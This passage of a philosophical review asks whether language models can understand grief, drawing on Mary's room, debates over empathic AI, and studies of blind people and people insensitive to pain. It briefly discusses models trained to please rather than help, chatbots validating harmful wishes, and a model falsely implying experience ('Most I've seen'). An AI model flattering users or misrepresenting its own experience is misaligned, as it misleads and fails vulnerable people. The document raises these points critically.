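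Lewis (1988), in *What Experience Teaches*, agrees that Mary gains something when she sees the tomato, but holds that she gains abilities rather than a fact. She can now remember seeing red, imagine it and recognise it. Elsewhere Lewis illustrated the idea with an imaginary machine. One part stores information and reasons from it, and another makes a template of each pattern the machine is shown so that it can recognise the pattern again. The machine might be unable to make a template from a stored description of a pattern it had never been shown. If so, Lewis thought, it would lack an ability but no information.

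The philosopher Wolfgang Schwarz warns against reading Lewis as saying that Mary gains only abilities. Schwarz thinks Lewis most probably used "information" to mean whatever rules out some way the world might have been. On that reading, a language model that has never grieved need not lack any information about grief. It still can't remember grieving, or recognise grief on feeling it again, so it has no experiential knowledge. A model that correctly labels a forum post as grief recognises someone else's grief from a description, which is not the ability Lewis meant. Lacking experiential knowledge does not affect explanatory understanding, which depends on getting the facts right.

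Jackson's original position has a similar consequence. He held that the felt quality of an experience has no effect on the physical world, which is what "epiphenomenal" in his title means. If so, whatever only a griever can know doesn't affect what the griever says or does, and an observer can predict the griever's behavior equally well without knowing it. Many people will find this hard to believe, since the widower seems to keep the coat because of how its smell makes him feel. But if feelings do have effects, an observer can learn about them from those effects.

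Jackson later accepted physicalism and decided that his argument must contain a mistake. But this change of mind was about what the world contains, and it gives no reason to think that Mary could have learned what red is like from her textbooks. It therefore does little to support the claim that a language model could learn what grief is like from text.

Kind's reply is more promising, because she disputes that having an experience is the only way to find out what it is like. People often use imagination for this. Someone in a furniture shop pictures a sofa against the wall they have just painted. A hiker who knows other trails in a desert and has seen pictures of an oasis can work out what it would be like to walk to one there. Kind calls this imaginative scaffolding, because the hiker takes experiences she has had and adds, removes or changes parts.

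Paul could answer that scaffolding works only for familiar kinds of experience. Kind then asks what makes a kind of experience new. People who have climbed Mount Everest say it changed their lives. Yet an experienced climber may already have climbed Kilimanjaro, used an ice axe and an oxygen mask, and faced danger and near exhaustion. Climbing Everest is a new kind of experience for this climber only if climbing that one mountain counts as its own kind. By the same standard, tasting each new strawberry would be a new kind of experience, and Paul doesn't want to say that.

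The same problem arises with grief. Suppose a woman has buried her father, gone through a divorce and left a house she loved. She has already felt much of what the widower feels, though never all at once or about a husband of forty years. Whether widowhood would be a new kind of experience for her depends on how finely we divide experiences into kinds. A student who has lost nobody has less experience to draw on, but has probably been homesick and waited up for someone who was late. Kind's account fits the view that experiential knowledge comes in degrees, and that the woman has more of it than the student.

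Kind's reply offers much less support for understanding in a system that has never felt anything. Kind's imaginer, like Nagel's, starts from her own experiences, and Kind disagrees with Nagel only about how far imagination can take her from there. A language model can do something that looks similar by combining what people have written about homesickness and widowhood to describe a loss that nobody has described before. The result may be accurate and useful, but it is still only a description. Kind's reply would better support the case for a machine that already had some feelings, since it might be able to imagine its way from a simple sense of lacking something to yearning. Nobody has shown that any existing system has such a feeling.

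Lewis also allowed that neurosurgery, or magic, might put someone who had never seen red into the same physical state as someone who had, and so give them the abilities without the experience. Training alters a model's network directly, a little as surgery alters a brain. But training adjusts the network to predict what grieving people write, and a network can get good at that without entering any state like theirs.

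### Being moved by someone else's grief

Nagel and Jackson say nothing about how one person should respond to another. Montemayor, Halpern and Fairweather (2021), in *In principle obstacles for empathic AI*, do, and they claim that no advance in design or computing power will remove the obstacle they describe. They are writing about medicine, where a doctor may have to tell a patient that she has cancer. In outline, they argue:

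1. A doctor empathises with a patient by imagining what this moment is like for her, guided by the doctor's own emotional response to her.
2. Doing this well takes attention, which a wish to help directs towards what matters to her.
3. AI systems have no emotional response to the patient and no wish to help her. They represent her situation and apply rules or statistical inferences to it.
4. Therefore AI systems cannot empathise with her, however well they identify her emotions.

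They support the first two premises with clinical research. A patient may mention in an anxious voice that her headache kept coming back, then say no more until she senses that the doctor has noticed her anxiety. Patients fail to follow about half of all medical recommendations. Trust in the doctor best predicts whether patients follow a recommendation, and that trust depends heavily on whether the doctor seems worried when they describe something worrying. Cancer patients who felt that their doctor empathised with them during the diagnosis later looked for treatment and support groups more actively.

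All these studies measured the empathy that patients perceived, so a machine that produced the same perception might produce the same benefits. Montemayor and colleagues anticipate this argument and call the imitation "empathy*". They object that it would deceive some patients, such as a person with dementia who believes that the machine cares. A patient who knows that the empathy is imitated might use the machine as a kind of smart journal. Montemayor and colleagues don't expect that to help as much as a person's empathy does, but they accept that only experiments can settle the question.

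Their argument doesn't depend on consciousness, although it may appear to. They say that a person doesn't need to feel any particular way to empathize, and that even a conscious computer would fail at this if it lacked the right motivation and attention. This makes it hard to tell which sense of understanding they deny to machines. They seem to mean shared feeling when they write about resonating with a patient's emotions, but their discussion of noticing what matters to her is closer to grasp of significance. They don't deny machines explanatory understanding, since they grant that AI may become quite good at cognitive empathy.

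On significance, they claim that a machine could pick out what matters to a patient only by accident, because no intention to help guides it. This seems wrong as it stands. A system that does this in thousands of different cases is not lucky, any more than a smoke alarm that goes off whenever there is a fire. A narrower version of the worry is harder to dismiss. Developers train models partly on which replies people prefer, so a model might learn to notice what would please the widower rather than what would help him. Often the two coincide, and then its good advice would be partly luck. One test is whether the model still brings up the stairs after he has made it clear that he doesn't want to hear about them.

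Montemayor and colleagues also draw on Ludwig Wittgenstein, who observed that people don't find out they are sad by noticing that their heads are hanging. They add that no one empathises by remembering how their own face looks when they are sad and matching it to someone else's. They think an AI system could only do this kind of matching. But a language model works from what many other people have written, so it doesn't need to start from its own case. Similarly, a historian who uses letters and parish records to work out how a village responded to an epidemic can be right about how the villagers felt without necessarily empathising with them.

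Whether AI can be empathetic depends largely on how empathy is defined. *Empathy in AI for Health and Care Settings* (2026) notes that health care usually defines it as understanding a patient's feelings and communicating that understanding. AI systems could plausibly meet that definition. Requiring them to feel something as well sets a higher standard than the profession normally uses.

The psychologist Anat Perry argues that people have limited time and emotional energy and must choose whom to give it to, so someone who receives their empathy learns that he matters to them. In *AI will never convey the essence of human empathy*, Perry (2023) argues that AI gives up no such time or energy. It would answer anyone else just as warmly, so the widower can't infer from its warmth that he is important to it. Perry offers this as one reason why people value a reply less once they learn that AI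 wrote it, a pattern that *AI-Generated Empathy* (2026) finds across recent studies. A friend who gives up her Saturday to sit with the widower shows him that he matters to her, whatever she says.

Tagesson and Stenseke (2024), in *Do you feel like (A)I feel?*, reply to Perry that a parent's empathy is valuable even to a child who doesn't recognise it, so whether empathy is real can't depend on the recipient's attitude. They also cite an experiment in which people who learned that empathy is unlimited became more empathic and more willing to hug someone from another group. The person hugged would be unlikely to value the hug less after learning the reason for it. Finally, they imagine a personalised AI that treats its user as more important than anyone else.

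The hug is a good counterexample to the idea that empathy must be scarce to be worth having, although the person giving the hug still chose to give it. The personalised AI is less convincing because, if a company builds the same devotion into every customer's copy, each customer has little reason to feel chosen.

Perry's argument is about what a recipient can infer from a reply about its sender. It doesn't show that a chatbot lacks explanatory understanding or a grasp of significance, because a reply that takes no effort can be as accurate as one that takes a great deal. If Perry is right, the widower shouldn't take a chatbot's condolences as a sign that he matters to it, even if the chatbot understood his loss perfectly.

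Inzlicht, Cameron and colleagues (2024), in *In praise of empathic AI*, defend machines that express empathy. They cite Perry, as well as Montemayor and colleagues, for the view that language models are not empathic and perhaps never can be, but they explicitly set that debate aside and ask only whether AI's expressions of empathy benefit people. They think these often could. In their own informal tests, which used prompts based on well-known psychology experiments, ChatGPT didn't tire of expressing empathy or withhold it from strangers, and it expressed empathy equally for different groups. These tests show only what the system wrote on those occasions, not how it treats people in general.

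One of their comparisons does bear on understanding. People who empathise with someone sometimes break rules of fairness to benefit that person, whereas ChatGPT declined to and cited the rules. Emotion can therefore distort judgement as well as inform it. A friend who is very upset for the widower may not be able to bring herself to mention the stairs. Bailey's account of humane understanding encourages the idea that emotion makes an adviser better at seeing what matters. This counts against that idea, because although emotion sometimes helps in this way, it sometimes leads an adviser to give one concern too much weight.

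Inzlicht and colleagues also worry about the opposite mistake, that an AI that gives unlimited sympathy may validate selfish or harmful wishes. They leave open whether AI has the moral discernment to avoid this. A chatbot that told the widower month after month that he was right to stay, while he fell twice on the stairs, would fail to grasp what was at stake for him, however kindly it wrote.

*What Is Required for Empathic AI?* (2024) suggests settling part of the dispute by asking what the empathy is for. An AI care assistant may only need to work out what a patient needs. In psychotherapy, or treatment for a long illness, many writers think the patient has to feel truly cared for. The widower might ask a chatbot how to tell his children that he isn't ready to move, and get good help even though it doesn't care about him. But if he wants someone to be sorry that his wife is dead, the chatbot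 can offer only words of sympathy.

### Having something at stake

*Why care resists coding* (2026) describes care as a practice grounded in mutual vulnerability. A friend who sits with a widower will lose people too, and may already be thinking about her own husband. A language model has nobody to lose, and on some accounts this prevents it from understanding why any loss matters.

In 2019, the neuroscientists Kingson Man and Antonio Damasio proposed building robots with vulnerable bodies that they would have to look after. The robots would be made partly of soft materials and have sensors to register damage to themselves. The proposal draws on homeostasis, the process by which living things keep internal conditions such as temperature and blood sugar within narrow limits. Damasio thinks feelings are how a mind registers whether homeostasis is going well. He and Man thought that such robots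 might develop something like feelings, and might come to care about what they did.

A stronger argument starts from the same ideas:

1. Things matter to a living being because they can go well or badly for it.
2. Nothing goes well or badly for a present-day AI system.
3. Only a being for which things can go well or badly can grasp that something matters to someone else.
4. Therefore, no present-day AI system can grasp why a loss matters.

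The third premise goes beyond Man and Damasio, who asked how a machine might come to care about anything. It is also the premise that a defender of machine understanding has most reason to reject.

In *Embodiment in Multimodal Large Language Models*, Kadambi, Aziz-Zadeh, Damasio and colleagues (2025) make a related case about models that take in images and video as well as text. They distinguish external embodiment, which means acting in the world as a robot does, from internal embodiment, which means continuously tracking and regulating one's own internal state. Engineers have worked mostly on external embodiment. According to Kadambi and colleagues, nobody had yet given a multimodal model internal embodiment in anything like its biological form. A model can therefore interpret the word "hunger" without ever having needed anything. They argue that an animal's signals from its own body differ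 from inputs like sound or video because the animal must keep them within limits to stay alive.

Some of their evidence concerns failures of perception, which have little to do with whether a machine needs something to lose before it can understand loss. They report that models struggled with point-light displays, in which a few moving dots mark the joints of a walking person. People see the walker at once, but one model mistook a slightly rotated display for a constellation. A later model did better, though small rotations could still cause it to make mistakes. They expect further training to fix many such failures.

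Kadambi and colleagues also cite simulations of artificial agents that had internal states to maintain. The agents helped one another only when those states were linked, so that each agent's condition depended on the other's. Kadambi and colleagues hope that similar links could make AI systems more cooperative with people. The result is similar to Hofer's suggestion that partners regulate each other's bodies, and that this regulation is lost when one of them dies.

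It also exposes a gap in the case for self-maintaining machines. A robot that has to keep its battery charged has only its own survival at stake. It might develop something like fear but get no closer to grief, because grief is about losing someone else. To have a loss like the widower's, a machine would have to depend on a particular other being and keep responding to that being after it was gone. The linked agents are a small step in this direction, but their link is only two numbers that rise and fall together, which is much simpler than the attachment formed in forty years of marriage.

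A defender of machine understanding can accept all this and still deny the third premise, because knowing what someone values is different from valuing it. A museum curator may know why a community holds a carved figure sacred, how its members would want it displayed and what would insult them, without holding it sacred herself. If she does her job well, few people would say that she has failed to understand its importance. Similarly, the widower's estate agent could know that the widower would rather sell to a family than to a developer, without sharing that preference.

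While asking whether people can empathise with ChatGPT, Currie considers whether it might understand loss conceptually without having any emotional point of view on it. Currie ultimately rejects this idea for two reasons. The first concerns how a language model connects words to the world. The second, which Currie offers only as a possibility, is that emotion concepts are special, so that something incapable of emotion could not make sense of them at all.

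The primatologist Frans de Waal held a similar view about people. In a passage Currie quotes, he wrote that without emotion we would be like Mr Spock in *Star Trek*, forever wondering why others feel as they say they do. Researchers can test whether this also applies to machines. If it does, an emotionless system should be unable to explain why the widower refuses to clean the coat. A language model can explain it easily, but people have often written about the clothes of the dead, so the model could be repeating them. A better test would use something few people have written about, such as a broken radio that the wife had always meant to mend. The model would have to work out from the couple's history why he won't throw it away.

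Having no stakes seems more likely to affect motivation than understanding. An adviser to whom nothing matters has no reason of its own to keep giving the widower's loss its proper weight when he repeats himself, or when someone else would profit from a quick sale. Montemayor and colleagues cite psychopathic patients as a warning, because they can be very good at cognitive empathy while feeling no remorse. This supports the distinction between comprehending and caring. The comparison with a machine is imperfect, however, because psychopathic people have bodies and wants of their own, and they may understand what others want partly because they want things themselves.

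The distinction may also be less clear when someone's values conflict. The widower wants to stay in the house and to stay independent, and he may not know which he wants more, so knowing what he values doesn't tell an adviser what to recommend. A friend would probably fall back on her own sense of what makes a life go well, which she has because her own life can go well or badly. A language model would have to rely on what people in similar positions chose and what they later said about it. That could be a poor substitute for having values, though it could also be an advantage if the friend's sense of a good life doesn't suit him. On this point, the argument from stakes leaves it uncertain whether a machine can fully grasp the significance of a loss.

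### What other people's words can teach

People also learn about grief before they have lost anyone. Children read novels in which a parent dies, and adults read memoirs or listen to a widowed neighbour. It would be odd for people to keep turning to such descriptions if they could teach nothing about what an experience is like.

Cath (2018), in *Knowing What It Is Like and Testimony*, examines whether people can understand an experience they haven't had, mostly with examples from war. Karl Marlantes, a war veteran, wrote *What It Is Like to Go to War* partly for young people who might have to fight and politicians who might send them. The philosopher Nancy Sherman has interviewed hundreds of veterans but has never been to war. Cath accepts that, in a sense, Sherman doesn't know what war is like, but thinks it misleading to say that her years of study have taught her nothing about it.

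Cath's solution is to treat "knowing what it is like" as similar to "knowing where" or "knowing when". To know where the best coffee is, a person has to know an answer to the question of where it is. Similarly, to know what war is like is to know an answer to the question of how it feels. Other people can supply true answers to that question. But they can't pass on the way of knowing those answers that comes from having felt the thing oneself, which Cath calls the phenomenal way. Suppose a friend points to a photograph of a café's interior and says it serves the best flat white in Norwich. The listener has learned something true about where to get good coffee, but still couldn't find the place.

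A memoir of widowhood can likewise teach a reader that yearning may be sweet as well as painful, or that the evenings are worse than the funeral. A language model can learn the same things if it understands the words, and it can learn them from far more accounts than anyone could read in a lifetime. This would give it much of what explanatory understanding requires, and would also help it grasp significance where writers have explained why something mattered to them.

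*What Is It Like to Know?* (Schulman, 2017) opens with a well-known speech from the film *Good Will Hunting*. A psychologist tells a gifted young orphan that he could recite everything written about Michelangelo and still not know what the Sistine Chapel smells like. The psychologist then asks whether he himself would know how hard the young man's life has been because he had read *Oliver Twist*. The chapel example makes the same point as Jackson's argument about Mary. That objection holds for language models. The *Oliver Twist* objection is that a story about one orphan doesn't describe another, and a machine can address it as a person would, by asking the young man about himself.

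Unlike a machine, a human reader still brings her own experience of attachment to a memoir. A fifteen-year-old girl who has never been bereaved has loved her mother, been homesick at camp and perhaps panicked when she couldn't find her parents in a crowd. When a widow writes that she still listens for a key in the door at six o'clock, the girl can remember listening for someone herself. Such memories are Kind's scaffolding, and they may take her part of the way towards knowing what the widow's evenings are like. A system without feelings can learn that widows listen for keys, and can predict that the sound of a neighbour's key will upset this one. Authors also leave out what readers like the girl can supply from memory. A novelist may mention only the key, and a language model has to get the rest from other passages that spell it out.

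## People who lack a sensation or have not had the loss

Some real people are in a position a little like Mary's. People blind from birth grow up hearing others talk about colour. A few people have never felt physical pain. Nearly everyone has tried to comfort a friend over a kind of loss they hadn't had themselves. If understanding an experience requires having had it, these people should misjudge the experience they lack in ways that people who have had it don't.

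Researchers have looked for such misjudgements by comparing people who have had an experience with people who haven't. These comparisons mostly provide evidence about explanatory understanding, because they measure how well people judge or predict something. They can't show whether a blind woman who knows a lot about red also knows what it looks like.

### Colour without sight

Marina Bedny, a cognitive neuroscientist at Johns Hopkins University, traces a common intuition about blind people back to John Locke. The intuition is that a blind person could learn that marigolds are yellow and tomatoes are red, but only as arbitrary facts, without any deeper understanding of colour (quoted in National Eye Institute, 2021).

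Testing this requires questions that people can't answer by repeating facts they've heard. Most blind people agree that school buses are yellow, which they can only know because someone told them. Kim, Aheimer and colleagues (2021), in *Shared understanding of color among sighted and blind adults*, found that people born blind share more than such facts with sighted people. They expect two bananas to be the same colour and understand why, and they think two strawberries are more likely to match than two cars. A person could work this out without being told, by knowing that strawberries ripen in much the same way and that buyers choose the colour of their cars.

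Hauptman, Keil and colleagues (2025), in *Learning visual appearance from language is mediated by causal intuitive theories*, tested whether blind people reason this way. They asked 19 adults blind from birth and 59 sighted adults to guess how many colours various man-made objects have. The 60 objects came in pairs of similar shape, such as a fairy-tale book and an instruction manual, or fruit sweets and mild painkillers. In each pair, having many colours helps one object do its job but is irrelevant or distracting for the other.

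Sighted participants' answers had an average correlation of 0.72 with those of a separate sighted group, compared with 0.59 for blind participants, where 1 would mean that they ranked the objects identically. Both groups gave more colours to the objects that benefit from them, by about the same margin, but they explained their answers differently. One sighted person said that the fairy-tale books at home were colourful, while a blind participant said that such books are for children and that colours catch a child's attention. Blind participants seem to have compensated for never having seen the objects by reasoning about what people make them for.

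It didn't compensate completely. When Hauptman and colleagues looked only at the difference within each pair, the two sighted groups' answers correlated at 0.86, while blind and sighted people's answers correlated at 0.51. Other studies have found similar gaps in detail. Kim, Elli and Bedny (2019), in *Knowledge of animal appearance among sighted and blind adults*, compared 20 people blind from birth with sighted groups of 20 and 35. According to *Haptic Compensation in Blind People’s Conceptual Representations*, both blind and sighted participants in that study judged elephants and rhinos to be larger than bears and cows, but only the sighted judged bears to be larger than cows. *Gestural and Verbal Evidence of Conceptual Representation Differences* reports that blind and sighted people share much knowledge but differ in fine detail, most of all about animals. When asked to list an animal's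 features, blind participants named fewer sensory ones than sighted participants did.

A language model's explanatory understanding of grief could have similar gaps. The model might be able to state what widowed people tend to keep, but not whether this widower would mind losing the coat more than the garden.

*Haptic Compensation* also describes an earlier study by Connolly and colleagues, which found a different kind of gap. Most of the blind participants could accurately name the colours of fruits and vegetables but didn't use colour when sorting the foods into groups. This may have been sensible, since colour is of little use to a blind person choosing vegetables. But an adviser to a grieving person would be at fault for leaving relevant knowledge unused in this way. Suppose a chatbot can explain why a dead wife's coat matters when the widower asks. If he later asks for a plan to clear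 the hall and it puts the coat in the charity pile, it has failed to grasp the coat's significance, because it gave no weight to what it knew. A test that only required the chatbot to explain why people keep clothes would miss this failure.

Hauptman and colleagues also gave their questions to an early version of GPT-4 that had learned only from text. Its estimates correlated at about 0.5 on average with those of both blind and sighted participants, which was lower than the correlations between people. Within the pairs, its answers correlated at 0.6 with those of blind people but at only 0.23 with those of sighted people, and the lower figure could be due to chance. They infer that people and language models learn about colourfulness differently, and they leave open whether GPT-4 had anything like a blind person's idea of what the objects were for. They tested only one model, and a newer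 one might do better.

When GPT-4 was asked to explain its answer about instruction manuals, it began "Most I've seen", though it had never seen a manual. Sighted people often explain themselves this way, and the model had learned from their writing. If a chatbot says it knows how hard the first Christmas is after a death, it may be right about that but just as misleading about where its knowledge comes from.

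Colour is an easy case in one respect, because sighted people talk about it constantly and can correct one another when they look at the same banana. But only a widower remembers how his wife's coat smelled when she came in from the cold, and nobody else can check his description. The studies of blind people therefore give good reason to think that language can convey much about things people perceive in common, but less reason to think it can convey private memories.

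### Judging pain without having felt it

People with congenital insensitivity to pain feel little or no pain from injuries, starting at birth. In most of them, the small nerve fibres that carry pain signals don't work properly. As children they may break bones or burn themselves without noticing. They still live among people who wince and complain, so they have many chances to learn what hurts others.

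In *Is pain the price of empathy?* (2006), Nicolas Danziger and colleagues compared people born unable to feel pain with people who feel it normally. Both groups gave similar ratings of how much painful situations described in words would hurt, and they were about equally likely to see pain in a person's face. When the groups watched videos of painful events without seeing or hearing the victim react, the people who had never felt pain gave lower ratings on average, and their ratings varied more. They also found the videos less upsetting.

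What they had learned about pain therefore served them well when someone described the situation or showed pain on their face, but less well when they had to judge from the event alone. Conversations with a chatbot mostly resemble the easier conditions, because people describe what happened and often how it felt. But grieving people also mention things in passing. The widower might write that a neighbour kindly cut back the roses, without saying more. If his wife planted them the year they moved in, he may be more upset than the message suggests. Researchers could test language models on messages like this, with and without a sentence expressing the feeling, to see how much the models' judgement depends on it.

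Among the people who couldn't feel pain, judgements of other people's pain depended strongly on affective (emotional) empathy. Danziger and colleagues found no such link in the comparison group. They concluded that a person doesn't need a normal experience of pain to recognise and feel for someone else's, but may greatly underestimate it without enough empathy to compensate. If an emotional response compensates for the missing sensation, a machine with neither may have no way to compensate. The study can't show that only emotion would work, though, since every participant had emotions.

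In a second study, described in Jarrett (2009), *The empathic powers of those who can’t feel pain*, Danziger and colleagues scanned the brains of 13 people with the condition and 13 without it while they watched videos of injuries and of faces in pain. In both groups, the videos activated the insula and the anterior mid-cingulate cortex, two areas that researchers associate with pain. One popular theory, that people understand another's pain by simulating it with the brain's own pain system, would have predicted little activity there in people who have never felt pain.

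Danziger's team suggested that these areas respond to the unpleasant emotional meaning of what a person sees, and not only to pain. Both areas are also active when people are excluded or grieving, so the participants may have drawn on that kind of distress to empathise with an injury. More activity in these areas went with stronger physical arousal in the people who could feel pain, but not in those who couldn't. Only in the group who couldn't feel pain, people who scored higher on an empathy questionnaire showed more activity in regions near the midline of the brain that help people take another's perspective. This group seems to have relied less on bodily responses to reach similar judgements.

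Brain scans are weak evidence of how someone understands another person's pain. *Placebo analgesia and its opioidergic regulation* (2015) points out that two people can use the same brain area for different purposes, and that these two areas also respond to mental effort and to anything that stands out. The paper uses experiments with placebo painkillers to argue that empathy for pain is grounded in one's own pain. This is compatible with Danziger's results if people who feel pain use it to understand others, while people who can't feel it find another way. *Pain suffering and the self* describes evidence of this from people born without a limb. They are distressed when they see an injury to the body part they lack, but they seem to infer the other person's pain rather than feel an echo of it in their own body.

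The normal ratings of described situations also need some caution. Researchers have found it hard to discuss pain with people who don't feel it, partly because some of these people use the usual language of pain to avoid seeming strange. They may therefore know what others would say about a trapped finger without having much idea of how it feels. That knowledge may be enough to predict how another person will react, but it is poor evidence that someone knows what the pain is like or shares the feeling.

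### Judging touch by one's own skin

The studies of pain suggest that people can work around a missing sensation, but a study of gentle touch suggests that an unusual sensation may be harder to set aside. In *Reduced C-afferent fibre density affects perceived pleasantness and empathy for touch* (2011), Morrison and colleagues studied ten people from Sweden with an inherited mutation that reduces the number of thin nerve fibres in the skin, including C-tactile fibres, which respond to slow stroking. Their faster touch fibres were intact, according to *Tactile C fibers and their contributions to pleasant sensations*, a review that describes the same ten people.

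The participants rated strokes on their own arms at various speeds and touch they watched between other people. They found slow stroking less pleasant than people without the mutation did, and changes in speed affected their ratings differently. Scans of the posterior insula, where signals from these fibres arrive, showed no particular response to the speeds that suit the fibres best. The participants' ratings of observed touch closely followed their ratings of touch on their own arms. Morrison and colleagues concluded that people judge touch between others from their own experience of touch, whether or not that experience is typical.

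Ten people is a small sample, but a later study supports the first half of the result. In *Nav1.7 is required for normal C-low threshold mechanoreceptor function*, six people with a different mutation, which mainly causes insensitivity to pain, also found slow stroking less pleasant than other people did, but this was not true of faster stroking. It is less clear whether C-tactile fibres alone make touch pleasant. *Aβ-CT Affective Touch* (Case, Madian and colleagues, 2023) cites cancer patients whose surgeons had cut a spinal cord pathway that researchers thought carried all signals from C fibres. The operation reduced the patients' sense of pain, temperature and itch, but did not reduce how pleasant they rated touch.

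Morrison and colleagues compared how touch felt to people with how they judged touch they saw others receive. They didn't ask whether the people in the scenes enjoyed being touched, so the study doesn't show whose judgments were more accurate. It shows only that people with an unusual sense of touch judged others by it. This could mislead them in everyday life. Even after years of watching couples hold each other, a man who has never much liked having his arm stroked may not see why a widow misses it so badly.

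A language model has no sense of touch, so it would have to rely on what people have written about touch to estimate how much the widow misses her husband's hand. Its estimate may be closer to the average person's than the man's is. But people who dislike being touched may write about it less often than those who enjoy it, in which case the model would overestimate how many grieving people want a hug. Building on Morrison's method, researchers could ask the people in the videos how pleasant the touch was, then compare their answers with judgements by people with the mutation, people without it and a language model.

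*Chronic Pain Modulates Empathic Responses in People with Spinal Cord Injury* compared healthy people with people who had lost all feeling below the chest through injury in adulthood. The injured participants scored lower on questionnaires about taking other people's perspective and feeling concern for them. This could be an effect of losing sensation, but a serious spinal injury changes many other things in a person's life. The study also found that chronic pain made injured people less inclined to respond helpfully to others' pain, even though it gave them more experience of pain than most people have.

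### Having been through the same thing

Most people expect someone who has been through a similar event to understand another person's feelings more accurately. About 77% and 81% of participants predicted this in two of the studies in *Different faces of empathy* (Israelashvili, Sauter and Fischer, 2020). Israelashvili and colleagues also expected this when they began.

In 2010, Hodges and colleagues showed recordings of new mothers to 20 women who had never had children, 20 who were pregnant for the first time, and 20 who had just had a first baby. The closer a viewer's experience was to that of the recorded mothers, the more concern she expressed. The recorded mothers also felt better understood when they saw the responses of viewers with closer experience. But those viewers were no more accurate about what the mothers had thought and felt, and viewers who were new mothers themselves tended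 to project their own experience onto them.

Israelashvili and colleagues point out that, with only 20 women in each group, the experiment could easily have missed a modest difference in accuracy, and that Hodges and colleagues didn't set out their criteria for accuracy in advance. The experiment does show that perceived empathy can differ from empathic accuracy, since the recorded mothers felt better understood by women who were not measurably more accurate about them.

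A grieving widower choosing whom to talk to may feel less alone with a widow, even if she is quite wrong about what he minds most. Hodges and colleagues also found that people perceived more empathy where there was more disclosure. A widow can honestly tell him about her first year alone, whereas a chatbot could produce the same sentences, and perhaps the same comfort, only by claiming a loss it hasn't had.

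Israelashvili and colleagues tested accuracy with far more people, 803 American adults across four studies. In the first study, participants watched young women describe something bad that had happened to them, and rated how strongly each woman felt ten emotions, including anger, sadness, guilt and worry. The researchers scored accuracy by comparing these ratings with each woman's own. Participants also said how familiar the experience was to them. Before the viewing, the researchers told some participants to imagine how the woman felt and others to imagine themselves in her place.

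People who said the experience was more familiar were less accurate at judging what the woman felt. In the first two studies this held only for those who had tried to imagine her feelings, but in the last two, which used new videos, it held whatever instructions people received. Across all four studies, a participant whose reported familiarity was one standard deviation above average would score an estimated 0.37 of a standard deviation lower on accuracy. Being told to imagine the woman's feelings did not by itself make people more or less accurate.

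Distress seems to be part of the explanation. In the fourth study, people who had been through something similar felt more upset and overwhelmed as they watched, and people who were more upset judged less accurately. Those with similar experience also felt more sympathy and concern, which went with slightly better accuracy, but not enough to cancel out the effect of distress. About half the link between familiarity and lower accuracy remained after the researchers accounted for both. In the second study, participants who rated how they themselves would feel before rating the women attributed stronger emotions to the women, and judged them less accurately, than participants who rated the women first.

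A widowed friend could go wrong in the same way. If she found Sunday evenings unbearable, she may keep the widower company then and not notice that he dreads the mornings. A language model has no grief of its own to remember or be overwhelmed by, so it should not make this particular error. But it can still assume that he resembles the typical widower it has read about, and that mistake would leave him just as alone in the mornings.

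These studies don't show that having been through something makes a person worse at understanding it. The link is a correlation, and participants rated their own familiarity. In the first study, they could count an experience as familiar if it had happened to someone they knew, so a participant who had watched a friend's marriage break up might have given the same rating as one who had divorced. Rating habits could also produce part of the link. Someone who tends to pick high numbers would report more familiarity and would be further from the women's answers on any emotions the women had rated low. The women's ratings may also be unreliable, particularly in the first study, where they rated their feelings about a year after making the recordings.

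The stories were not about bereavement either. The first study's videos were about fear of a break-up, signs that a partner was cheating, a fight with a parent, and the shock of coming home after living abroad. Later videos included a parent's illness, which is closer to bereavement. People often have mixed feelings about a quarrel, so someone who remembers being furious in their own may overlook another person's guilt. It is unclear whether widowed listeners make similar mistakes about grief.

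Understanding a hardship also involves judging how hard it is, and experience may interfere with that too. Ruttan, McDonnell and Nordgren (2015) found that people who had come through a distressing experience, such as bullying, judged someone who failed to cope with it more harshly than people who had never faced it did. They seemed to think it was easier to overcome. They also judged someone who did cope more favourably than others did, so they were not harsher in general. People still going through the experience weren't harsh in this way, so the harshness seems to come from having got past it.

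This result is more directly relevant than the accuracy studies to whether someone grasps the significance of a loss. A neighbour who sold her own house within months of her husband's death might correctly predict that the widower will put off the estate agent again, but see the delay as weakness. She would be underestimating his loss because she remembers how she overcame hers. A daughter who has never been widowed might be more patient with him. Neither this result nor those of the other studies necessarily applies to grief. Few people speak of failing to endure a death, and the bereaved may be gentler with one another than people who survived bullying are with its victims.

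A study of bereavement could settle much of this. Researchers could record recently widowed people talking about their week, then ask them what they had felt and what they would most hate to be told. Listeners who had lost a partner, a parent or nobody close would try to predict the answers, as would a language model working from a transcript. The researchers would need to measure how recent and how painful the listeners' own losses were, since distress seems to make listeners less accurate. They should also ask the speakers how well understood they felt by each reply without telling them who it came from, since speakers might otherwise prefer a reply just because it came from another widowed person.

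### What these people still had

Everyone in these studies had a body and feelings, and most had probably loved someone, so the results don't show that sensation and experience matter less than people think, or that a language model can understand grief about as well as a person can. A man who has never felt pain may know fear, exhaustion and heartbreak, and Danziger's team thought that people like him might use such feelings to understand an injury. A woman blind from birth can hold a fairy-tale book, hear someone read from it, and remember liking stories as a child. When she infers that the book has many colours, she knows from her own life what it is like to want to please a child.

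The Science News article *I feel your pain, even though I can't feel mine* quotes the pain researcher Marco Loggia, who asked how people can empathise with a dog that has hurt its tail, or how a man can understand menstrual pain. People have no tails, but they have been hurt, and a man with no womb has probably had cramp. This is an example of Kind's imaginative scaffolding. The studies show how well people manage this when they lack one experience, but not what would happen if they lacked all of them.

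*Congenital Insensitivity to Pain and Headache* (2005) reproduces the case report of one of Danziger's patients, a 32-year-old shop assistant who had never felt pain. As a child she broke her nose and an arm, and burned herself badly by sitting on a radiator. She gave birth twice without anaesthetic and felt no pain. She had also never had a sense of smell. Then her younger brother died suddenly in a car accident. Three weeks later she had an intense headache, as though she were carrying an enormous weight on her head, and couldn't concentrate at work. The headache, her only memory of physical pain, faded after a few days and was gone within two weeks.

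The timing may have been a coincidence, or she may have come to remember her distress as physical pain, though her doctor recorded the headache when it happened. The researchers who reported her case think grief can sometimes cause pain without any signal from the nerves that normally detect injury. Even if they are wrong about the headache, she had neither pain nor smell and her brother's death still affected her severely, so it seems that neither sensation is necessary for grief. Touch might be necessary, since she was ticklish and could feel an itch.

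This woman could grieve, and anyone who thinks that a language model can't understand grief because it can't smell a coat would have to explain why. Her case fits better with the view that a language model chiefly lacks relationships like the one she had with her brother. She had known him all his life, and had presumably quarrelled with him, worried about him and relied on him. The case doesn't show that a system without such a history can't explain what she went through. Even a system with no relationships might predict that she would struggle at work, but it would have to do so without the kind of feeling that the people in Danziger's experiments could draw on.

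## How language models represent touch and other sensations

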